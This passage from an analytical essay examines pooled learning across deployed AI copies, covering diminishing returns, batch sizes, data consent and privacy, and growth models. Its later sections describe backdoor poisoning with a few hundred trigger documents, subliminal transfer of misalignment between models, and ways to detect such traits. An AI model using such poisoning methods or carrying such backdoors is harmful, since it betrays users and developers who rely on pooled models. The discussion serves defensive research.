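After n experiences, the pool has probably met the situations whose probability is well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. Setting p_k equal to 1/n puts the boundary at rank

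K = (cn)^(1/a).

The share of work beyond that rank is approximately c K^(1 − a) / (a − 1). Substituting for K shows that it shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(a − 1)/a).

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived this law for a program that simply memorises what it has seen. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, points out that researchers had also found it in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. Novikov's version of the formula gives these values for the share of work that is still unfamiliar:

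| Experiences in the pool | a = 2 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 32% |

Going from a thousand experiences to a million cuts the unfamiliar share of the work about 32-fold if a is 2, but less than twofold if a is 1.1. With the longer tail, nearly a third of the work is still new after a million experiences, which is consistent with the reader's argument. But Patel's doubt about the millionth copy also holds. Even if a is 1.1, the millionth experience adds only about 1/1,900 as much coverage as the thousandth, because each rare case is a tiny part of the work.

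Pooling makes up for much of this. If the number of copies grows with the number of experiences, a thousand times as many copies can use each new lesson. The total benefit of a lesson then falls by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 1,900. With a = 2, it falls by a factor of 32.

The table counts experiences, and each copy has many. In this model, a thousand copies working for a thousand days learn exactly as much as a million copies working for one day.

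The length of the tail of real work is uncertain. With a = 2, the ten most common situations would make up 94% of all work, and with a = 1.1 they would make up 25%. Anthropic found more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations with its model Claude, and the top ten accounted for 24% of the conversations. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The tail therefore appears to be long, but each of these tasks is a broad type of work that may contain thousands of situations, and the share of the top ten is weak evidence of how quickly the rare cases thin out.

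### What the model leaves out

People and AIs generalise as well as memorise. A bookkeeping copy that understands why a deposit is not yet income can handle kinds of deposit it has never seen. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves this out, along with transfer and interference between skills. If copies generalise well, the pool needs far fewer of them to cover the same work.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studied more structured data, in which small patterns combine into larger ones according to rules. When a network learned to classify such data, its error fell at the rate the simple model predicts, but only after a long initial phase. When it learned to predict the next token, the frequencies of the patterns did not affect the eventual rate. The formula may therefore be wrong for next-token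 prediction, the task on which language models do most of their early training.

Forgetting limits the pool in a different way. Suppose that each time a situation comes up, the model learns it with probability w if it is unfamiliar and forgets it with probability u if it is familiar. In Novikov's model, the familiar share of work then levels off at

w / (w + u).

With w = 0.9 and u = 0.1, this is 90%, and no number of extra copies will raise it.

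Situations also change. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Tax rules change too, so some of what the copies learn one April will be out of date by the next. If lessons last only a year, a developer with few copies can't learn to handle all the rare situations just by waiting, because old lessons expire as new ones arrive. Having many copies is then more valuable than the simple model implies.

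The model also measures a situation's importance by how often it occurs. A hospital might face a major train crash on one shift in a million. A pool of a thousand shifts has a 0.1% chance of including such a crash, while a pool of a million has a 63% chance. That one record might be worth more than many thousands of routine ones, provided the AI can learn the right lesson from a single example.

### How many experiences training can use at once

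The gradient from one experience points partly in a useful direction and partly in a random one, and averaging many of them in a single step cancels much of the randomness. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how far this helps. If a batch contains B experiences, the best expected progress from one step is

maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B).

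B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In the simplest case, it is the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A batch of size B_noise gives half of the maximum progress. A batch a hundred times larger gives 99%, so a hundredfold increase in experience does not quite double the progress.

The critical batch size is the size beyond which making batches larger brings little further benefit. It varies between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues report useful batches of tens of thousands of examples for recognising images and of millions for agents that play the video game Dota 2. They also found that the noise scale, which they use to predict the critical batch size, grows as a model improves, so a better model can learn from more experiences at once.

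Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit more directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, using language models with one billion and seven billion weights. They took saved versions from various points in training, continued each with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest that did not noticeably raise the error. For both models, the limit started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. McCandlish and colleagues' formula therefore helps explain why there is a limit but does not reliably predict where it lies.

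Reinforcement learning is closer to learning on the job. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems. The model needed about 123,000 attempts in total to reach a target score with batches of 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per update, but 1.6 times as many with batches of 16,384. On the same hardware, training took 8.4 hours with batches of 8,192 and 14.7 hours with 16,384. With a different training method, the batch size above which the model needed more attempts in total was between 2,048 and 4,096.

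Suppose a million copies each finish one task a day, and B_noise is 10,000. The developer could use all the records in one training step, which would waste most of them, or in a hundred steps of 10,000 records each. The hundred steps would achieve far more, but after the first few, the records would come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. Cursor's fast training cycle is meant to avoid the problems this staleness causes.

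The copies would have to do new work between updates to keep every record fresh. A five-hour cycle allows about five updates a day, however many copies there are. With one step per cycle, 50,000 copies would supply five batches of 10,000 and achieve half the maximum daily progress, so another 950,000 copies could at most double that progress.

A pool that covers many trades would probably have a higher limit. Gradients from bookkeeping and hospital rosters differ more than gradients from two mathematics problems, so a reliable average takes more of them. But the published measurements cover general text, games, images and problems with clear answers, and none covers a mixture of office jobs.

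### Lessons that take a year

Some lessons take a long time to learn, however many copies are at work. Suppose a copy estimates the cost of building projects and finds out a year later whether it was right. A million copies could make a million estimates at the same time, but the results would still arrive about a year later. From the pooled results, the copies would learn a great deal about which estimates go wrong, including the effects of rare events such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

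However, the copies would have had only one chance to try a method and see the result. Testing a change to the method would take another year, so ten rounds would take ten years regardless of the number of copies.

A developer can shorten the wait by training on records of old projects that other people planned, but these don't show how the copy's own plans would have turned out. The developer can also reward early signs of success, such as staying within budget for the first month. This is risky because a copy might save money on the foundations and cause much larger costs later.

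Experience over time can sometimes replace extra agents. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared teams of different sizes that kept memories of earlier tasks. Performance rose with both team size and experience, but a smaller team that learned better from its experience could outperform a larger one in the long run. Larger teams used more computation per task, and a team of three best balanced computation and performance. The agents learned through memory instead of weight updates, so the result is only a rough guide to pooled training.

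### Copies that make the same choices

Copies with the same weights tend to try the same things. If every bookkeeping copy records unclear payments as invoices, a million copies may all record the same mistake, and none of their records will show what happens when a copy asks the customer instead.

Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy (2018), in *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulation to show how much this matters. A group of agents learned to swing up a hanging pole attached to a moving cart and balance it. An agent earned a reward only when the pole was nearly upright and steady, so it had to complete a series of pushes before it could discover that they led to a reward. Every agent could use what the others had observed.

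With one method, all the agents drew the same optimistic conclusion from the shared data and followed the same plan. With another, each agent chose a new random plan at every step, so the agents tried a variety of plans but abandoned them before they could succeed. Under both methods, results improved slowly or not at all as agents were added. The successful method gave each agent its own random numbers at the start, which made each interpret the shared data slightly differently. Each agent kept its numbers throughout, so it also stuck to its approach. Groups using this method learned to balance the pole within 20 seconds, and their results improved quickly as the number of agents grew.

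Statistics offers a way to see how costly similarity can be. If n copies each make an estimate, and any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, then their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand copies are worth about 91 independent ones, and a million are worth about 100.

Deployed copies would differ more than this example suggests, because they work with different customers, tools and problems, but they share the same blind spots. A developer could ask some copies to try unusual methods, but many of those methods would give customers worse results. A firm may be happy to benefit from other firms' experiments but not want any in its own accounts.

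In *AgentPSO* (2026), agents improve their reasoning instructions by learning from one another. Their performance on a mathematics test rose as the group grew from two agents to four, then fell slightly with five. Redundancy may also explain this drop, but the drop is too small to show that five is a real limit.

### What is true in only one firm

Much of what a copy learns is local knowledge. In the study of thirty people and their agents, about 30% of a person's criteria for good work were not shared by most of the others. A firm with five copies can draw only on those five copies' experience for this kind of knowledge, even if millions of copies work elsewhere.

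The simple model shows how this limits the value of a larger pool. Suppose that 30% of the situations a copy meets require local knowledge, and that its own firm has supplied 1,000 experiences. Let U(n) be the unfamiliar share after n experiences. The copy's total unfamiliar share is

0.7 × U(n) + 0.3 × U(1,000),

where n is the number of experiences in the whole pool. With a = 2, increasing the pool from a thousand to a million cuts this share from 2.2% to 0.7%. A further increase to a billion brings it down only to 0.66%, because almost everything that the copy still doesn't know is local.

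Lessons learned from one user can also harm work for another, as other users' requirements did in the ShareMem coding test. If one building firm asks for a £500 deposit on every job and another charges £500 for an inspection, a copy that has learned the first firm's rule will make mistakes in the second firm's accounts.

One safeguard is to compare evidence from several users before sharing a lesson. In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for written instructions, and tested it with eight simulated users over six days. Each night, the system compares cases where an instruction worked with cases where it failed, and tests any proposed change before giving it to all users. The researchers argue that a single user rarely supplies enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix for that user's circumstances.

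Requiring several separate cases before accepting a lesson is a safeguard, but it makes rare lessons harder to learn. If a developer requires ten cases instead of one, a situation must be about ten times as common for the pool to learn the lesson from the same amount of experience.

A model can still learn from many users how to find out what one user wants. *APM* (2026) tested this on style preferences, using a classifier that chose how the model should respond to each person based on their earlier conversations. Training the classifier on 4,000 people instead of 500 raised its win-loss ratio from 1.23 to 1.79. Longer conversation histories also helped. Methods that looked up examples or summaries did not improve with more users, apparently because the language model was bad at working out a style from them.

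### What researchers have measured

Experiments show that training on more user data keeps improving a model, but by smaller amounts. *Vela* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights on examples of user behaviour. The first 4,700 examples raised its score on a related test from 51.5 to 59.2. Using 75,000 examples raised it only to 63.0, so the first 6% of the examples produced two-thirds of the improvement. Average scores on general tests also rose, from 55.8 with the smallest set to 58.2 with the largest.

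At a much larger scale, *ScaleToT* (2026) describes a system that models the behaviour of people who rarely use a service. A language model wrote out its reasoning about some of the 366 million users, and the system inferred the rest from similar profiles. A standard measure of prediction accuracy rose from 0.766 to 0.772 as the share of users with written reasoning went from zero to 20%, but adding written reasoning for the other 293 million improved it almost no further. Predicting behaviour is, however, a much narrower task than learning a trade.

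Training environments are more closely comparable to trades. Each is an artificial setting with its own tasks, rules and often tools. In *RLVE* (2025), training in more kinds of environment improved performance in 50 unseen environments. More data from the same environments was not enough, though each could generate unlimited problems. A copy working in a hospital may therefore add more to a pool of bookkeeping copies than another bookkeeping copy would.

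In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments from zero to almost 2,000. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains were largest between 10 and 500 environments and smaller after that.

More variety can also make a model worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), the success rate in familiar kinds of environment peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. In unfamiliar kinds, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each environment supplied 256 training samples, so the decline did not come from having less data per environment. Training on a more carefully chosen set of environments gave better results than training on all of them. A developer therefore can't assume that adding another trade will help the shared model.

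Studies of agent teams measure how well agents divide up a task, not how much a shared model would learn from their work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found no significant difference in quality between groups of 64 and 256 agents, and about 45% of the agents in the larger groups chose to do nothing. In Zarov, Course and colleagues' *Avalon-M1* (2026), a lead agent with up to eight specialists scored 39.0% on difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Across a wider set of tests, a single agent achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain when it could write as much text as the whole team.

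No published experiment varies the number of deployed copies across many occupations and measures how much the shared model improves. Coding companies could run a smaller version now by training separate models on the records of 1%, 10% and 100% of their users and testing them all on new users' work. That would show how quickly returns diminish in programming, but a whole economy could have a much longer tail of rare tasks.

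## What may enter the pool: consent, privacy and harmful lessons

So far the estimates have assumed that a developer can learn from everything its copies do. In practice many records never reach the shared model. Suppose the hospital copy draws up a roster for a holiday weekend, the ward runs short of nurses on Sunday, and a manager corrects the plan. Before other copies can benefit from the correction, the record must get through five filters:

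1. The hospital's contract must allow the developer to train on it.
2. Software must remove names and other private details.
3. The developer must expect the model to learn something from it, which rules out most routine work.
4. Checks must find no sign of a harmful lesson.
5. The model trained on it must pass its tests before release.

### Whose records a developer may use

The leading developers treat personal and business accounts differently. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that the company may train on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that the company does not train on organisations' data unless they opt in, including data from its products for schools and healthcare.

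Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out similar rules for personal accounts. The policy tracker ConductAtlas quotes a clause for businesses stating that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", but Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers that join its Development Partner Program. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, from October 2026, makes training depend on a setting called Keep activity.

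| Developer | Personal accounts | How a user can stop training | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training allowed by default | Opt out or use a temporary chat | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Training if the user's setting allows it | Change the setting or use an incognito chat | No training unless the customer joins the partner program |
| Google | Training if Keep activity is on | Turn Keep activity off or use a temporary chat | Different terms may apply |

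Anthropic's rule on using data from personal accounts for training dates from 2025. The company presented it as a choice users make in a pop-up window, but *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The settings have exceptions. When a user rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic receives the whole conversation and may use it for training. Google likewise uses recent chats that accompany a user's feedback, even when the "Keep activity" setting is off.

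These terms exclude most of the experience that Patel's scenario needs, because copies would do much of their work inside organisations. The remaining data probably includes plenty of programming, since Anthropic's consumer rules also cover its coding tool, but few hospital rosters. Some permitted records would also be incomplete, because Anthropic leaves out raw content that Claude fetches from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the conversation. A training record might therefore contain a finished roster but not the staff list used to make it. Google's notice covers more, including information from connected apps and the steps the model takes.

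Lessons that take years to emerge can be learned only if the developer keeps the records that long. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended data storage from 30 days to five years for users who allow training on their data. Five years is long enough to compare a construction estimate with the final cost.

A model may retain what it learned from a user's data after the user withdraws consent. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning training off does not remove the user's data from models already trained or from training already under way. In a deployment loop, each release would normally start from the one before, so a lesson could persist for many releases after the user withdrew permission.

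### A discount for data

Patel expects commercial pressure to weaken these defaults. In August 2026 he predicted that developers would subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, especially those involving hard and valuable work, much as Google gives away search. Developers might also withhold their best models from firms that refuse. A firm could not easily switch developers, because it would have to swap an assistant with months of experience of the business for one with none.

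Anthropic already requires customers to give up some control over their data to use certain models. Under its terms, a customer that uses a "Covered Model" must let Anthropic keep the customer's data and review it for safety, even if the customer had previously negotiated zero retention. The clause does not permit training, so it is still far from the bargain Patel describes.

A discount also cannot settle every question of consent. The hospital's records describe nurses and patients who never signed its contract, and the building firm's accounts contain its customers' addresses and debts. A developer that wants such records has to protect these people, who gained nothing from the deal.

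### How one client's secret reaches another

Suppose the building firm's records include its sealed bid for a school, £412,350. Training on that text makes the model more likely to produce each of its tokens. If the figure appears often, the model may memorise it. A rival using the same model could then get the figure by asking for a typical bid or by typing the start of the sentence for the model to finish. Reinforcement learning may add to the danger. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites another 2026 paper on how reinforcement learning, even on harmless facts, amplifies leaks of private data that a model has memorised.

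OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. These filters can catch a phone number or a patient's name, but they are less likely to catch the bid, because it looks like any other sum of money and doesn't identify anyone.

Developers can control access to information more strictly in pooled notes than in pooled weights. In Hu and colleagues' ShareMem, which keeps each user's preferences separate, the surrounding software decides whose preferences an agent can look up, so a cleverly worded request cannot open another user's store. In Li and colleagues' XferAgent, the detailed record stays with the agent that produced it. An agent that needs help compares its task with the shared lessons locally and sends out only the labels of the best matches and their similarity scores. However, a language model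 still writes the shared lessons and could include the bid in one of them.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, so the developer does not need to recognise the secrets. Let D and D′ be two collections of records that differ in a single record, M a training procedure that involves some chance, and S any set of models that might result. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

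P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose training without the bid has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that reveals £412,350. If ε is 2, including the bid can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

To achieve this, the developer computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceed a fixed length. It sums the gradients, adds enough random noise to hide any one of them, and divides by the number of records in the batch. With twice as many records, the same noise has half the effect on the average, so a large pool makes it easier to learn common lessons privately.

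Rare lessons are harder to learn under a strict privacy guarantee. If only one hospital has dealt with a major train crash, its record can't change the shared model much, whether it contains a secret or a valuable lesson. The limit loosens as more records support the same lesson. Leaving δ aside, k records can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε at 0.1, that factor is about 1.1 for one record and 2.7 for ten.

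The same arithmetic weakens the protection for a firm that contributes thousands of records. A guarantee for each record does little to hide a price that appears in all of them. The developer can instead protect everything from one firm as a single unit, but this requires more noise, which makes learning worse unless more firms contribute.

### What privacy costs in performance

The best-documented large test of differentially private training is Google's VaultGemma, which has one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest model with publicly released weights trained with differential privacy from the start. It guarantees an ε of no more than 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers detected no memorised training text, but the model was less capable than similar models trained without privacy. Google said private models perform roughly as well as ordinary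 ones from five years earlier.

This probably overstates the loss of ability in a deployment loop, which would add private lessons to a model that already has its general abilities. VaultGemma had to learn everything, including grammar, with the noise added. But its guarantee covers only short stretches of text, and a business would want protection for everything it contributes. Privacy protection may also make a model less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns a trade-off between protecting the training data and keeping a model from making things up. In bookkeeping, a model that invents a tax rule could be worse than one that never learned the rule.

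### A few hundred bad documents

A customer might also put a harmful lesson into the pool on purpose. Experiments so far suggest that a little sabotage could still do harm, even when mixed with the honest work of a million copies.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. The behaviour here was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for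 the largest.

The number of bad examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is closer to pooled learning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, probably because clean examples never contain the trigger, so learning from them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and compliance.

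In this study, 250 documents of average length contain 420,000 tokens. In the earlier example of a million copies, one copy reads and writes more than twice that in a day. If the result holds for much larger models and pools, a single malicious customer could supply enough text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive a developer's full safety training, or whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages its work, needs more examples.

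More training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors tested, but slowly, and at a rate that depended on how the bad examples had been mixed in. A developer can also limit what any one customer contributes, or accept a lesson only when several unrelated customers support it. An attacker would then need several convincing accounts. Differential privacy helps only if it covers everything a customer contributes, because a guarantee for each record gives little protection against someone who sends 250 records.

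### Traits hidden in harmless data

Content filters can't detect some harmful lessons. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment showing this, by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student model, which started from the same base weights as the teacher, on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. Other students picked up misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended.

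Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's. Deployed copies meet the main condition because they share a base model and the pool's records contain text that earlier copies wrote.

Ordinary language can also carry traits from one model to another. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that on-policy distillation can also transfer misalignment. Filtering removed 15% to 20% of the samples, but after three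 passes through the data the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

That result is directly relevant to the "hive mind" proposal, which might well rely on this method. The danger may extend beyond attitudes, since *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can also transfer this way.

There is good evidence that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on the adapter's rank and disappears when training changes all the weights. In one test, the share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with rank-32 adapters, but was 10.3% at rank 512. Even at rank 32, it was only 12.9% if the model had seen a standard opening instruction in training but not in the test. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1.

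These findings are reassuring for central training of a full model, but much less reassuring for pools of adapters. Copies of the same product also tend to start with the same instructions, and transfer was usually strongest when instructions matched.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Earlier defences against subliminal learning required the developer to know which trait to look for. Tracing a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it is not a reliable alternative, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). Averaging does not remove a trait that all the copies share either, such as a fault they got from the same teacher.

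Egan and colleagues turned this consistency into a way of finding the trait. They fine-tune one base model separately on several kinds of data from the same teacher. A useful skill should change the weights a lot for some tasks and little for others, while a hidden trait should change them by nearly the same amount each time. Suppose three updates move the weights by 1, 5 and 9 units in the direction of a skill, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait. In the plain average, the skill is five times as large as the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait now stands out. The full method does this for all directions at once by computing

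û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average update and S the matrix that records how the updates vary around it.

The researchers tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten kinds of task. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the update. In every task where they measured performance, they found a strength of subtraction that removed the preference without harming the student's work. Moving the weights much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a developer identify the trait.

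The success is impressive but narrow. All the updates were rank-8 adapters on one model, and the teacher had the same instruction throughout. The method always returns some direction, so a person must check whether it is a trait or a skill that every task uses. A pooled model would contain many such skills, like asking about an unclear payment. The tests did not include backdoors, which appear only under certain conditions and might vary too much between tasks for the method to find.

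Pooling makes each of these cases more serious. If a single copy picks up a bad habit from its own work, only one firm is affected, and copies elsewhere can serve as a comparison. After a pooled update, a million copies may have the habit at once, and their work becomes the training data for the next release. A developer could keep an older version running on part of the work, so that a sudden difference between the old and new versions would reveal a fault.

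### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety tests usually examine one fixed set of weights. If a developer changes the weights every day, a report on last month's model may not describe the one in use. Patel argues that governments should not build their rules around a check between training and release, because the two will no longer be separate stages. If a government wants to evaluate developers at all, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. He also knows of little research on how to ensure that a constantly updated model never becomes deceptive or gives in to manipulation.

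His point about separate stages holds for a copy that changes its own weights while it works, but it is weaker for central training, where the developer still decides when to replace the old model. Cursor, for example, tests every new version of its coding model before release, even on a five-hour cycle. A law could require the same of a general model without assuming that training ever ends.

Testing first matters because a fault can spread far before anyone looks. Even if inspections every 90 days always catch faults, one that arrives on a random day remains for 45 days on average. A million copies would do 45 million days of work in that time. If the fault makes the model willing to help with cyberattacks, finding it later does not undo the damage.

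Tests before release can miss faults too. The poisoned models in the study by Souly and colleagues behaved normally without the trigger, so they would have passed a standard test. Inspectors with more time could search for hidden behaviour and examine the whole process, including where the lessons came from and what the filters let through. Periodic inspections would therefore be most useful alongside a test of every release.

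### The cost in experience and time

A made-up example illustrates how much the filters might remove. Suppose a million copies each produce one record a day, 800,000 of them for organisations and 200,000 for people with personal accounts. Organisations permit training on 5% of their records, and people with personal accounts permit it on 60% of theirs. Software then rejects a quarter of the permitted records because it cannot separate the lesson from private details, and a third of the rest because no unrelated customer's record supports them. That leaves 80,000 records a day, or 8% of the total.

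| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| A day's work | 1,000,000 |
| Permission to train | 160,000 |
| Private details removed | 120,000 |
| Support from another customer | 80,000 |

The pool keeps 8% of the experience. In the simple model of common and rare situations, this makes the unfamiliar share of work about 3.5 times as large if a is 2, but about 1.26 times if a is 1.1. The loss of variety could matter more than the loss of volume. Organisations did 80% of the work but supply only 25% of the permitted records, and if no hospital gives permission, the model will not learn to write rosters from bookkeeping records, however many there are.

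Testing costs time. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that the new model makes a dangerous error in fewer than one task in 10,000. If p is the error rate and no test fails, the number of tests n must satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 30,000 tests. If each takes an hour and the developer can run 1,000 at a time, testing takes 30 hours. Added to a five-hour training cycle, this cuts the number of releases from about 34 a week to about 5. More computers would help, but not with a roster whose effects take a month to appear.

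Competition will make such delays harder to accept. Patel notes that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. He argues that if models learned mainly from deployment, a delay that long would lose four months of experience, and a rival with a weaker model could use the time to catch up.

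## Whether the loop speeds itself up

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Filters and testing delays reduce what a shared model learns in a month, but they don't determine whether that amount grows or shrinks over time. The loop could therefore speed up even with slow releases, or slow down even with fast ones.

### A growth model with a threshold

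The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Let A be the ability of the shared model, measured for example by the useful work one copy does in an hour. Let E be the usable experience that reaches the pool each year. Ability then rises at the rate

dA/dt = c E^b A^f.

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent b measures the return to more experience. Doubling E doubles the gain if b is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if b is 0.5. The exponent f describes how present ability affects further learning. It is positive if a better model learns more from the same experience, and negative if the easy lessons are gone and the remaining ones are harder. Groth (2010), in *Perspectives on learning-by-doing and learning-by-investing*, uses an equation of the same form for what people learn at work, with hours of labour in place of experience.

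People also give more work to better models, so let E grow in proportion to A^h. Substituting this for E gives

dA/dt = k A^(f + bh),

where k is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k A^(f + bh − 1).

If f + bh is greater than 1, this percentage growth rate rises as ability rises. If it equals 1, the rate stays constant and ability grows exponentially. If it is less than 1, the rate falls as ability rises.

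In this example, b and f are both 0.5. If h is 0.5, a model twice as good attracts about 1.4 times as much work, and f + bh is 0.75. If h is 1.5, it attracts about 2.8 times as much, and f + bh is 1.25. The table shows both cases and the steady case between them. Ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| Year | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
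| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | no finite value |

With h = 0.5, the first doubling takes about nine months and the fourth takes 15, because the extra work that a better model attracts is not enough to keep up the pace. With h = 1.5, the first doubling takes under eight months and the fourth less than five, because each improvement brings in so much new experience that the next comes sooner. The formula then reaches infinity in the fourth year, which is impossible in reality, so some limit that the formula leaves out must take over first.

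In the slowing case, each doubling of ability takes longer than the one before, whereas in an explosion the doubling times would shrink. Yearly gains still grow, from 1.4 units in the first year to 6.6 in the fourth, so users might reasonably call this acceleration.

The result also depends on the scale used for A. Replacing A with its square leaves the threshold at 1, but replacing it with its logarithm changes the threshold. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If each point stands for a fixed percentage increase in useful work, then useful work has grown exponentially. The index alone is therefore not enough to determine which side of the threshold AI is on.

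### A jump is a head start

Suppose continual learning arrives and multiplies a model's ability by 16 overnight. In the slowing case, the model would otherwise have needed four years to get that far, so the jump puts it four years ahead on the same curve. It stays four years ahead, but its advantage over what its ability would have been without the jump shrinks from 16 times at first to about 5 times after four years and about 2.4 times after twelve.

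A jump changes A once, while an explosion requires f + bh to be above 1, so Patel's "huge discontinuity" could happen whatever the exponents are. Faster releases don't change the exponents either. If they double c, every doubling takes half as long, but in the slowing case the fourth doubling still takes longer than the first.

The economist Boyan Jovanovic (1995) wrote that experience has raised human productivity in some industrial activities by several hundred percent, but he expected the gains on any single process to be limited, so that long-run growth depends on invention. A pooled model could likewise become several times as productive at bookkeeping and then improve very little until someone changed how bookkeeping works.

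### When chips limit the number of copies

So far the model has assumed that a developer can supply as many copies as people want, but every copy needs chips. If demand exceeds supply, a better model leads to higher prices or longer queues, and total experience grows only as fast as the chips allow. Let E grow at a fixed rate g. For ability to grow steadily, c E^b A^(f − 1) must stay constant, which means that

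bg + (f − 1) × (growth rate of A) = 0,

and so

growth rate of A = bg / (1 − f).

This requires f to be below 1. Ability then compounds at a constant rate that depends on g, the growth rate of the chip supply. If the supply stops growing, the percentage growth rate of ability falls toward zero.

The figures for 2026 fit this case better than the case with unlimited copies. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's programming interfaces, through which other companies use its models, handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later, with a 40% increase in the last three months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is more than tripling each year. Its *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) concluded that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The demand estimates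 are rough because they extrapolate from Google's traffic and from heavy use at large technology companies.

Chip production gives a range for g. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. It estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to match. The next table gives the yearly growth in ability that each rate would support.

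| b | f | Chips grow 3.3× a year | Chips grow 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3× | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.35× | 1.26× |
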